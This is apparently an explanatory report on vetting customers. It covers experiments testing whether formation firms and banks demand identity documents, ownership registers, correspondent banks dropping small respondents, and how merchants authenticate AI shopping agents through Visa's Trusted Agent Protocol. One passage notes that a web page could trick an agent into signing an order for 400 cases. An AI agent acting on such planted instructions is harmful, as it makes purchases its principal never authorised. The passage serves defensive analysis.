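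A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document, usually a passport. In 22 per cent of replies, the firm asked for no identification, and in another 26 per cent it asked for something weaker than a certified copy. The other 52 per cent were split about equally between requests for a certified copy and refusals to serve the customer.

The researchers also calculated that, outside the main American sample, a customer would have to email 12 firms on average before one offered a company without any identification. The average was 25 in tax havens, 12 in poorer countries and fewer than 8 in rich countries (a later paper by the group puts the rich-country figure at about 10). No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found firms in rich countries less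 compliant than those in developing ones. At least for this service, tax havens were stricter than rich countries, contrary to the usual picture of secretive islands and well-run rich countries. Rich countries had pressed tax havens hard to tighten their rules and had been easier on themselves.

American firms did especially badly. They did not answer more than three-quarters of the emails, but about 42 per cent of the firms that answered wanted no identification. Only ten replies from the sample of 1,722 American firms included a request for a notarised document.

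### Rules, threats and money

The table gives results for the international sample, as percentages of the emails sent. The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker identification.

| Version of the email | Emails | Asked for no identification | Asked for certified identification | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Cited the FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
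| Cited the rule and possible penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Suggested corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Suggested terrorist financing | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it probably wasn't the main problem. Mentioning international penalties didn't help much either. But among American firms, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, cut the share of emails that drew an offer without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. The IRS can pursue an American firm, whereas the FATF has no power over a company agent in Delaware.

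When firms were offered extra money, their requests for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. Their offers to proceed without identification also fell, though that second drop could be chance. Some firms apparently became less careful and others more wary. This is a weaker claim than Findley and colleagues' conclusion that a significant share of firms will take a bribe to break the rules.

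The corruption result also looks less alarming when firms that didn't reply are excluded. Fewer firms asked the Uzbek consultant for certified documents, but fewer firms answered him at all. About a third of those that replied asked for the documents, almost the same share as for the Norwegian. Regulators should worry that the share didn't rise, since the rules call for closer checks on riskier customers.

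It is hard to tell whether a firm that didn't reply was screening the customer out. The researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90 per cent ignored that too. Most of these firms were therefore probably not screening anyone. But some were, since the supposed charity adviser got no reply 13 percentage points more often than the baseline customer did.

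The researchers never bought a company, because signing legal documents with their false names would have been a crime. They ended each exchange once they knew what the firm required. A firm that seemed careless by email might have demanded a passport before taking payment, and one that asked for a certified passport might have accepted a forgery. The experiment measures what firms told a stranger they would require. It doesn't measure how many criminals obtain companies this way. Random assignment supports comparisons between emails but not between countries, which differ in many ways besides their rules. Finding firms by web search also misses those that get customers by word of mouth.

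### Ten years later, and the banks

The group repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the share of emails that drew an offer with no identification required rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent. Requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two lists of firms differed, so the decline may not be real, but a decade of new ownership rules had produced no visible improvement.

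Banks face much closer supervision than formation firms, so the group tested them too, this time using real companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists where the researchers registered them, including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea, Pakistan and Delaware, with Australia and New Zealand as the baseline. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks asking to open an account. The banks answered 22.7 per cent of the emails.

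According to the 2021 draft, a company's risk made almost no difference to how banks responded. According to the abstract published with Findley and colleagues' replication data, banks were moderately responsive to risk, but the effects were small. In both versions, the money a bank could make from a company didn't matter. A company with a turnover of $30 million fared no better than one with $500,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks knowingly accept risky customers for profit. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that banks follow fixed routines instead. More banks refused companies that were from Pakistan or insisted on secrecy, but banks didn't ask these companies harder questions.

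About a third of the replies requesting identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but didn't own them, so a bank could have checked an assistant's passport carefully and still not known whose account it was opening. Firms could easily make the same mistake with AI agents by verifying an agent's operator thoroughly but never asking whom the agent is buying for.

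### Who can look up an owner now

The United States tried to fix the problem with a central register. From 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the exemption covered more than 99 per cent of the entities that previously had to report, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

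The exemption became permanent in August 2026. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the rule spares millions of law-abiding owners a burden without compromising national security. FinCEN will delete what Americans have already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still name their foreign owners.

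Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemptions and stop the deletion. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemptions stay in force during the lawsuit, and that nobody outside the agency seems to know whether the deletion has begun. For now, an American company can again exist without telling the federal government who owns it.

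The wholesaler could never have searched this register, which Congress meant mainly for law enforcement. But the wholesaler is still worse off, because if fake clinics take 400 cases of gloves and disappear, the police now have one less place to look for the person behind them.

EU law required registers of company owners to be open to everyone until November 2022, when the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement in *WM and Sovim*, a case about Luxembourg's register. The court held that unrestricted access interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to write this into national law. Journalists and campaign groups qualify, as does a firm that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid any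 link to money laundering. The wholesaler could therefore apply, but a register may take twelve working days to answer a first request, so the answer could come after the gloves are due on Thursday.

A register also needs good checks to be reliable. Findley and colleagues found a "Mr Jesus Christ" in the British register, resident in "Heaven". Britain began to require directors and owners to prove their identity in November 2025, which should prevent entries like that one. It may not stop a nominee, who can prove her own identity and falsely declare that she owns the company.

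### Ten issuers, one of them lax

Suppose ten firms issue credentials to operators of AI agents. In each credential, the issuer certifies that the operator is a real business and that the issuer has identified its owner. Nine of the issuers reject 98 of every 100 false applications, while the tenth rejects only 20.

Dishonest operators who applied to the lax issuer would get a credential 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent if they picked an issuer at random. Finding the lax issuer takes little more work than the researchers did, which was to email every issuer and ask what documents it needed.

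Suppose 50 of 1,000 operators are dishonest. The 950 honest ones spread evenly across the issuers and all get credentials. The dishonest ones all go to the lax issuer, which accepts 40, and the other 10 give up.

| Issuer | Honest holders | Dishonest holders | Dishonest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strict issuer | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| The lax issuer | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| All ten together | 950 | 40 | 4% |

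A wholesaler that accepts any valid credential sees a failure rate of 4 per cent and may think the system works fairly well. The digital signatures are all genuine, so checking them doesn't help. The wholesaler needs to know who issued each credential and how that issuer behaves.

Refusing the lax issuer's credentials would help a great deal, though 95 honest operators would have to apply again elsewhere. The 50 dishonest operators would then try the strict issuers. If each applied to all nine, and the issuers made their mistakes independently, about 17 per cent, or roughly eight operators, would still get a credential. If the issuers shared their refusals, so that each dishonest operator got only one attempt, only about one would succeed. In practice a good forgery might pass all nine issuers' checks, but sharing refusals would still make repeated attempts harder.

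A single wholesaler can't easily tell which issuers are lax, because it may see only a few of each issuer's customers. An accrediting body could find out by sending false applications to every issuer, much as the researchers did, and removing those that accept too many. This seems promising, because in several countries that regulate formation firms, Findley and colleagues found that the firms almost always asked for identity documents. Written rules alone do less. Their strength accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in how firms behaved across the countries that the group compared for 2010. Accreditation would also fail if accrediting bodies competed for issuers' fees and one of them was lax, because lax issuers could then choose that one.

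If issuers were liable for their customers' fraud, lax issuers would have to charge more than strict ones. Suppose that each of the 40 dishonest operators cheats one seller out of $20,000, and the issuer must repay the seller. The lax issuer owes $800,000 and has 135 customers, so it would have to charge each of them nearly $6,000 to cover its losses. Strict issuers would have almost no such losses and could charge far less, so honest operators would switch to them. This works only if the lax issuer can pay. It might be a shell company itself, so accepting firms would want it to carry insurance or put up a deposit.

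Liability does nothing to stop a sanctioned buyer who pays in advance, because the seller has no loss to claim. An issuer that must cover every mistake also has more reason to turn away an honest two-person operator with no trading history. Such an operator takes longer to check than a large company and pays the same fee.

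## How banks withdrew from risky correspondents

Banks also have customers like the two-person operator, whose fees don't cover the time it takes to check them. Since 2011, large banks have closed correspondent accounts in every region of the world. Regulators wanted some of these closures, and Deutsche Bank paid a penalty for keeping two bad respondents too long. Other closures are de-risking, in which banks drop whole classes of customer. The worldwide figures can't separate the two kinds because both appear only as closed accounts.

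### Fewer relationships, more payments

The newest worldwide count comes from the CPMI (2023), a committee on payment systems hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It uses data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The series ended with the figures for 2022, and a BIS official still relied on it in October 2025 (Smets 2025, *Cross-border payments*).

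| Region | Change in relationships, 2011–22 | Change in dollar relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | −34% | −41% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% |
| Northern America | −19% | −19% |

The number of correspondent banking relationships worldwide fell by about 30 per cent. Over the same years the number of payments rose by 61 per cent and their value by 37 per cent, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). The average relationship therefore carried about 2.3 times as many payments as before.

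The CPMI counts the active correspondents for every pair of countries and adds up the counts. For example, if banks in Jamaica send payment messages to three banks in the United States, Jamaica has three active correspondents there. A correspondent counts as active after a single message in a year, so some of the lost relationships may have involved almost no business.

The CPMI publishes the value of payments by country, not by region. That value roughly doubled in Kenya and rose by 57 per cent in Jamaica. It fell by 58 per cent in Estonia, where Danske's branch had done business, and by 83 per cent in Cyprus, where FBME had. Regulators probably welcomed the loss of some of those payments.

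### Mergers, fines and small accounts

Researchers and officials have offered four explanations for why banks withdrew: they merged and needed fewer correspondent relationships, they feared penalties, vetting became too expensive, or the business earned too little.

Mergers explain the least about why banks withdrew from correspondents. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) points out that most mergers between major banks came before 2012. The smallest economies even gained local banks while losing correspondents abroad.

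There is better evidence that banks withdrew because they feared penalties. In June 2014 American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions, although it had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, treat the fine as a turning point. The distribution of business between any two countries across correspondent banks stayed about the same until 2014, then became steadily more concentrated in a few banks. But relationships were already disappearing in every region in 2012 and 2013, so the fine could have sped up the retreat but not started it.

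In surveys, banks also cited cost and profit. In a 2017 survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 per cent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said relationships were no longer profitable, because of the vetting or for other economic reasons, and 22 per cent cited compliance and reputation. Borchert and colleagues surveyed respondent banks, the other side of these relationships. Of 91 banks in 28 countries, 37 per cent said they brought in too little business to justify the extra vetting, 32 per cent blamed stricter enforcement, and only 3 per cent blamed weaker demand from their own customers.

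Neither group is a fully reliable source, because a correspondent may prefer to call a closure "strategy" and a respondent with weak controls has a motive to blame the rules. Still, both describe accounts that cost too much for what they earned. The U.S. Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations and also found that profitability was the main factor. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* explains that the cost of compliance is part of that profitability, so "low profit" and "expensive vetting" are largely the same explanation.

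### Dropping an honest bank

In a hypothetical example, a New York bank has three respondents. Vetting each one costs at least $60,000 a year, because someone has to read the documents, question the respondent and review its payments, however few there are. If a respondent turns out to be laundering money, the New York bank pays a $100 million penalty. The expected annual penalty is $100 million multiplied by the chance of this happening in a given year.

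| Invented figures, per year | Small Caribbean bank | Mid-sized bank | Large bank with suspect customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees earned | $40,000 | $150,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Cost of vetting | $60,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of a penalty | none | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected penalty | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$20,000 | +$80,000 | +$1,700,000 |

The New York bank drops the Caribbean bank, even though it believes the Caribbean bank is perfectly honest. A better record wouldn't help the Caribbean bank, since the expected penalty for serving it is already zero. The New York bank keeps the large bank despite that bank's suspect customers.

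Now suppose regulators triple the penalty to $300 million. The New York bank would then lose $300,000 a year on the large bank and drop it too, as the regulators intended. But *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) explains that a higher penalty also makes it worth spending more on vetting everyone. If the minimum vetting cost rose to $130,000, the mid-sized bank would also become unprofitable to serve.

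Enhanced checks on a correspondent account can cost a bank far more than maintaining the relationship. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank that put the cost of these checks at between £7,000 and £20,000 for one account. The relationship typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain.

The New York bank could charge more. If the Caribbean bank sends 500 payments a year, another $40 on each would cover the shortfall. A hotel buying an $80,000 generator would hardly notice the charge, but it would take a fifth of a $200 payment to a relative. In Borchert and colleagues' survey, the cost of access rose by an average of 35 per cent between 2017 and 2019 for respondents that kept it. The same increase would bring the Caribbean bank's fees to $54,000, which would still not cover the shortfall.

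### Risky countries and risky banks

Rice and von Peter compared the percentage change in each country's correspondent relationships between 2012 and 2018 with its growth, trade, perceived corruption and record with the FATF. Countries that the FATF repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their relationships than other countries. Short spells on the FATF's list of monitored countries had little effect. Losses were also larger in countries with greater perceived corruption, and smaller in those with faster growth and more trade. Years under US sanctions made no clear difference.

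So banks did take account of risk. But the data are by country, so they can't show whether banks examined each respondent carefully or de-risked, meaning they judged respondents by their country. Either approach would end more relationships in corrupt countries. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary and warn that it may miss cases in which banks treated a group of countries as one.

The size of a country's market made little difference in most of the tests. This does not rule out the fixed-cost explanation, which predicts that banks drop small customers first, because the fixed cost applies to each respondent bank and large countries have small banks too. A proper test would need data on the revenue from each account.

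### Payments and exports afterwards

Collin and colleagues studied what happens when the FATF puts a country on its "greylist" of places with weak controls. They compared monthly counts of customer payments between every pair of countries on SWIFT before and after each listing, using data from 2004 to mid-2014. A listed country received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world, but the number it sent did not consistently change.

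Losing correspondents should disrupt payments in both directions, so this one-sided result looks more like foreign banks turning away individual payments to the listed country. Payments from countries whose own controls were weak were also more likely to fall. This is harder to explain, because if banks were acting mainly out of fear of strict regulators, payments from strictly supervised countries should have fallen most. The data stop just as American authorities fined BNP Paribas, so they cover little of banks' later withdrawal from correspondents.

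Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They used surveys to find out when each of 23 local banks had lost correspondents, and they mapped those banks' branches. They then followed exporters in towns that had a branch of a bank that had lost a correspondent, and compared them with similar exporters in towns where no bank had yet lost one. Their matched sample had 23,751 firms.

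Exporters in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35 points less likely four years later. After two years their export revenue was 53 per cent lower than that of the comparison firms. They sold somewhat more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. After four years they employed about 12 per cent fewer people.

These effects are startlingly large for a town where one bank may have lost one of several correspondents. A later column by two of the researchers, IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), reports that firms whose own main bank lost a correspondent were 20 points less likely to export after four years. Those firms should suffer more than firms that merely shared a town with such a bank, so the 35-point estimate may be too high. Larger firms are more common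 in the second sample, though, which could account for part of the gap. *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, in the version accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies*, again reports significant losses of exports, especially among small and medium-sized firms, and finds that some firms closed.

Some of the lost trade may have been a cover for money laundering. Launderers often move money by paying for goods at false prices or for goods that don't exist. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny used the staggered dates of FATF evaluations to estimate the effect of stronger controls. They found that trade between countries fell by 4 per cent, mainly in goods that suit this kind of laundering, while foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent. But fake trade is unlikely to explain why the firms in Borchert and colleagues' sample laid off workers.

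### Sending money home to the Pacific

A Tongan fruit picker in Queensland wants to send $300 to her mother.

1. She hands the cash to a small money-transfer firm run by other Tongans.
2. The firm pays it, with the cash of many other senders, into its account at an Australian bank.
3. The Australian bank sends the combined sum to a bank in Tonga.
4. The firm's partner in Tonga collects it and pays each family.

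The firm's account is a nested relationship, in which the bank handles cash from people it doesn't know. Because the account also earns the bank little, it is an obvious one to close. Without it, the firm can't deposit the cash it takes in.

Such firms handle about 80 per cent of remittances to the Pacific by number, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Developments in Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2018). They charge around 40 per cent less than banks do for a transfer, and the smallest of them travel to villages that no bank serves. If the fruit picker pays $18 for a transfer now, a bank would charge her about $30.

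Pacific island banks have the same problem with their own correspondent banks. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Tide going out on Pacific banking services* (2021) describes Australian and New Zealand banks reducing their services to parts of the region or leaving. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Remarks at the Pacific Banking Forum 2024 Dinner* (2024), its governor named as an important cause the small payment volumes that come from small populations scattered over a very large area. Small volumes matter because the $60,000 file costs the same for a bank in Tonga as for one in Turkey.

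Deccan Herald's *Australia pledges more funds for Pacific banking amid China interest* puts the Pacific's loss of correspondent banking relationships between 2011 and 2022 at around 80 per cent. The CPMI's figures are lower. Relationships with banks abroad that receive payments from the islands fell by 63 per cent in Melanesia (which includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea) and 54 per cent in Polynesia (which includes Tonga and Samoa). The CPMI figure closest to the newspaper's is a 76 per cent fall in Melanesia's dollar relationships. Relationships for payments into the islands, which include remittances, fell by 46 per cent in Melanesia and 44 per cent in Polynesia. Micronesia had only 23 outgoing relationships left in 2022.

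A complete loss of access is rare. Rice and von Peter estimated that in 2018 only eight countries or territories could not receive payments through the network they mapped, and four Pacific islands could not send them. The cost of sending remittances still fell in most countries that lost correspondents, though it fell less where more correspondents had left.

### Where the payments went

If the New York bank drops the Caribbean bank, the Caribbean bank may become a nested customer of a bank in Panama that has an account with the New York bank. The New York bank would then handle much the same payments with less information about them.

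Direct evidence that this happens on a large scale is thin, because the CPMI data show individual messages but not the chain each belongs to. The indirect evidence is better. Rice and von Peter found that links between pairs of countries disappeared at only half the rate of relationships between banks. They also used deposits between banks to map possible routes in 2018, and found that at least 14 per cent of country pairs had a direct link, another 74 per cent could pay through one third country, and 6 per cent needed two. This shows that longer routes exist, but not how many payments use them or did so before the retreat.

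Rising SWIFT traffic is also ambiguous. It could reflect more trade or, as the ABA Banking Journal notes, longer payment chains, since a payment that passes through three banks generates more messages than one that passes through two.

In *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe*, Borchert, de Haas and colleagues (2021) used a survey of 93 banks and found that local banks had partly replaced lost correspondents with new ones from Russia and Austria. In one documented case of rerouting, Danske diverted shell companies' payments from Deutsche Bank to another American bank.

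A longer chain brings more checks, because every bank has to screen the payment. Smets describes this as costly duplication. But the extra checks don't make up for the missing information if each bank sees only what the previous one passed on.

The claim that exclusion drives money into unregulated channels has weaker support. Rice and von Peter note that most countries that lost correspondents received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012, which might mean people had turned to informal networks, cash or cryptocurrency. It might also mean that more people had emigrated, or that the remaining correspondents handled the payments. They also found that countries perceived as more corrupt receive more $100 bills, but people in such countries have always had reasons to want dollars. Some senders who lose a cheap legal service surely turn to an illegal one, but nobody seems to have measured how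 many.

### Statements, shared files and closure rules

In October 2014 the FATF told banks to judge customers case by case and not to cut off whole classes of them. Neither this nor its 2016 guidance stopped banks from withdrawing, and the number of correspondent relationships fell in every region in every year up to 2022. It might have fallen faster without them, but neither could make the Caribbean bank's business worth the $60,000 cost of checking it. A change the FATF made to its standards in February 2025 may help more, because countries should now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, which could lower that cost. The CPMI's series ended too early to show whether it has.

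Shared KYC databases are also meant to reduce the cost. A respondent files its documents once, and every correspondent uses the same file. Rice and von Peter describe several, including Mansa, a platform for African banks that opened in 2018, and an information-sharing network that more than 400 banks had joined by 2019. Suppose that $45,000 of the $60,000 is spent on collecting and verifying documents and the rest on monitoring payments. If three correspondents split the $45,000, each pays a total of $30,000 and makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the Caribbean bank. But if a respondent has only one correspondent left, that correspondent has nobody to split the cost with, so sharing may help least in places like Micronesia, unless someone else pays for the file. Correspondents also still answer to their own regulators and may repeat the checks anyway.

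Project Mandala, a BIS experiment, goes further by having the sender's bank run every compliance check that applies to a payment and attach a proof that the other banks can verify without repeating the work. Smets reports that the project has tested this for sanctions screening and for limits on moving capital. Neither Mandala nor the databases have yet produced a measured recovery in correspondent relationships.

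The US Treasury's 2023 strategy recommended that supervisors set consistent expectations and that bank examiners be trained in the effects of de-risking. It also suggested that banks look for ways to give charities and money-transfer firms more notice before closing their accounts (Orrick, 2023), but did not require them to.

Governments have since introduced binding rules on account closures, but with other customers in mind. An American executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directed regulators to stop citing "reputation risk" and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. In Britain, payment providers that end a contract made on or after 28 April 2026 must generally explain why and give 90 days' notice, up from two months. The notice gives a money-transfer firm time to look for another bank, but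 neither measure stops a bank from dropping a respondent that loses it $20,000 a year.

A subsidy would give banks a reason to keep risky correspondents' accounts. Deccan Herald reports that Australia promised more money in 2024 to support Pacific countries' financial systems. Governments can justify a subsidy when losing an account would hurt a whole island more than keeping it would cost a bank, but taxpayers then pay for part of a private bank's checks.

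### The cost of vetting an agent's operator

The glove wholesaler would face the same calculation. Suppose it takes $500 of staff time to vet an AI agent's operator properly, including finding out who owns the operator. A large operator with thousands of business customers would repay that within days, but a two-person operator that brings in $30 of profit a month would take almost a year and a half. The wholesaler is likely to refuse small operators without vetting them, or to refuse everyone from countries it doesn't know, because sorting by size or country costs almost nothing.

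Some of the refused operators will send their orders through the large one. The wholesaler then deals with them anyway, and relies on the large operator to tell it when an order is theirs.

Verifying a signature with software costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so an operator's size doesn't matter for that check. Tracing a company's owner still takes somebody's time. No law requires the wholesaler to vet most buyers, so unlike a bank, it can accept an unknown operator for small, prepaid orders and put off the $500 check until the operator asks for credit.

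Small operators would gain most from a check they could reuse. An operator that pays $500 once and shows the result to 50 sellers spends $10 per seller. The sellers would have to make sure that the operator hadn't bought its check from the most lenient issuer.

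## Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol: how a merchant recognises an agent

Honest AI agents shop online in the same way as card thieves' software, as Lev Brodsky of the payments firm FinteqHub explains in Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026). An agent might go straight to one product, fill in the checkout form in two seconds without moving a mouse, and pay by card at three in the morning from a computer in a data centre. Many fraud systems would refuse the payment because of this resemblance.

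Shops have good reason to be suspicious of automated checkouts, because thieves run software that tries one card number after another until one works. Forestell (2025), Visa's head of product, reports in *From bot to buyer* that the company saw transactions by malicious bots rise 25 per cent in six months. If 99 of every 100 automated checkouts at a shop come from thieves, a fraud system that refuses all 100 is right 99 times. The other refusal is a false decline, and the shop loses an honest customer.

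Software that identifies itself can be blocked before it reaches the checkout. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchant sites with a simple program and an automated browser, both of which identified themselves. At 105 of the sites (18.9 per cent), neither could read the home page. The share was 29 per cent for retailers and 43 per cent for the 35 travel sites. Three of the four large merchants they examined more closely blocked both tools from the pages with offers. These figures count blocked visits, so they don't show how often merchants decline agents' payments.

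The visiting programs identified themselves in the user agent, a line of text that every browser sends with its requests. Any program can copy that line, so a shop that accepted every program labelled as a shopping agent would soon accept ones run by thieves too.

### Signing a web request

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, gives software a better way to identify itself. The sender signs chosen parts of a web request with its private key and lists the parts it signed. The receiving site rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the sender's public key to check the signature.

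Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is its current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. An operator publishes its public keys at a web address it controls and includes that address in every request. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then recognise the operator by that address on later visits. The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

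Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone to approve an operator, so a two-person firm can use it on the same terms as Google. This also lets an operator with a bad record abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software.

### An order for gloves, step by step

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth and adds a list of approved agents. Suppose the dental clinics' agent wants to buy 20 cases of gloves from the wholesaler with a company card.

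1. The agent's operator applies to Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for AI agents. If Visa approves the agent, the agent's public key goes into Visa's directory.
2. The agent opens the wholesaler's page for gloves and signs the request with its private key.
3. The wholesaler's software, or Cloudflare on the wholesaler's behalf, checks the signature before showing the page.
4. At the checkout the agent sends another signed request, which it marks as a payment, with details of the buyer and the card.
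5. The wholesaler passes the card details to its payment processor, which approves or declines the payment as usual.

The signature covers several items, and each guards against a different kind of misuse.

| Signed item | What the wholesaler's software does with it |
|---|---|
| Site and page | Rejects a signature that the agent made for another shop or page |
| Time of creation and expiry | Rejects a request outside that period |
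| Key identifier | Finds the agent's public key in Visa's directory |
| Nonce, a number for one use only | Rejects a request that it has already seen |
| Tag | Distinguishes browsing from paying |

*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare does this check. Its software confirms that the request has a signature, looks up the key, and checks the time, the nonce and the tag. It then rebuilds the signed text and uses the key to check the signature against it.

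The nonce and the time limit together guard against copied requests. The wholesaler's software keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and can delete each one when the signature expires. Cloudflare's experimental toolkit for merchants uses a time limit of eight minutes. With that limit, a shop receiving 1,000 signed requests a minute would need to store about 8,000 nonces. With a limit of 24 hours, the longest Meunier and Major recommend for Web Bot Auth, it would need to store 1.44 million.

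Web Bot Auth on its own is less strict. It doesn't require a nonce, and it lets an agent sign just the site's name. Anyone who copied such a request could reuse the signature on any page of that site until it expired.

Visa's protocol and Web Bot Auth are not yet fully compatible. The September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth requires every signature to have the tag "web-bot-auth" and says a site may ignore signatures with any other tag. Visa's protocol uses its own tags for browsing and paying. The draft allows several signatures on one request, so an agent could send both a Web Bot Auth signature and a Visa one.

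A signature on the site and page also leaves out the body of the request, where the agent would write "20 cases". An agent can add a fingerprint of the body to what it signs, but Web Bot Auth doesn't require it. For payments, Visa also issues a one-time code and a token, a substitute card number that works only for one merchant and one amount. If someone changed 20 cases to 200, the new total wouldn't match the token's amount.

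With the buyer's consent, the agent can also pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number and a reference to the card account. The wholesaler can use these to find the clinics' existing account and fill in the order form.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a given address signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Visa's directory also shows that Visa approved the agent that uses this key.

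Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), a project page on the code-sharing site GitHub, tells merchants that they can verify that an agent is legitimate and has the user's permission to act. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that a valid signature shows that a request comes from "a trustworthy source". Both claims may well be true of most approved agents, but checking a signature can't establish either, because they depend on how carefully Visa vets operators and how honestly the operators behave afterwards.

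Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide, explains that the agent signs the buyer's identity details with the same private key as the request. The wholesaler can therefore be sure that the operator's software sent those details, but the signature would be just as valid if the operator had never checked whether the clinics exist. The wholesaler relies on the operator for that check, as New York banks relied on Danske's Estonian branch.

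A card payment provides some evidence that doesn't come from the operator, because the bank that issued the card had to identify the cardholder. Cloudflare's toolkit also describes Visa asking the user for a passkey, a login stored on the user's own device. But the wholesaler learns only that the payment went through, not what is in the bank's file, so the cardholder could be a shell company with a valid card. While the agent is only browsing, the wholesaler has no payment evidence.

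A signature also doesn't show that the agent is behaving properly. If a web page tricks the clinics' agent into ordering 400 cases, the agent signs that order just as it would sign a sensible one. An approved agent could also copy every price in the wholesaler's catalogue. The same prompt can produce different answers, according to an International Monetary Fund note cited by Gordon, so testing an agent before approving it is of limited help. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, calls for "continuous validation of agent behavior" in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*. He adds that a signature can include limits on spending or types of merchant, and that Visa can quickly revoke a token. The next section covers signed authorisations of this kind.

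### What Visa checks before it approves an agent

Visa has made little public about how it approves agents. When Visa launched the protocol, Birwadker told VentureBeat that approved agents meet its standards for "trust and reliability" (*Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*). He did not give the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long approval usually takes.

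Visa's later statements describe aims more than procedures. *AI agents and security* argues that in payments between businesses, someone must confirm that a request came from the right software and also that the agent has permission and acts for a legitimate, verified business. That standard is right for the glove order, but the wholesaler can't tell from it whether Visa traces who owns an operator, looks for hidden customers behind the operator, or tests how well the agent resists being tricked.

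Visa's directory is already in use for business purchases. In July 2026, Visa and Lianlian, a Chinese payments company, announced that Lianlian's agent had found a supplier and bought a product sample with support from Visa's Agentic Directory (Visa and Lianlian, 2026). The purchase shows that the system works when everyone is honest, but to judge the vetting, a merchant would need to know how many applicants Visa refuses and how many approved agents it later removes.

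Visa earns fees when agents pay by card, so it gains from approving more of them. But it would suffer if merchants came to associate its approval with fraud. How much care Visa has reason to take also depends on who pays for an agent's mistakes, which a later section covers.

### Mastercard's Agent Pay

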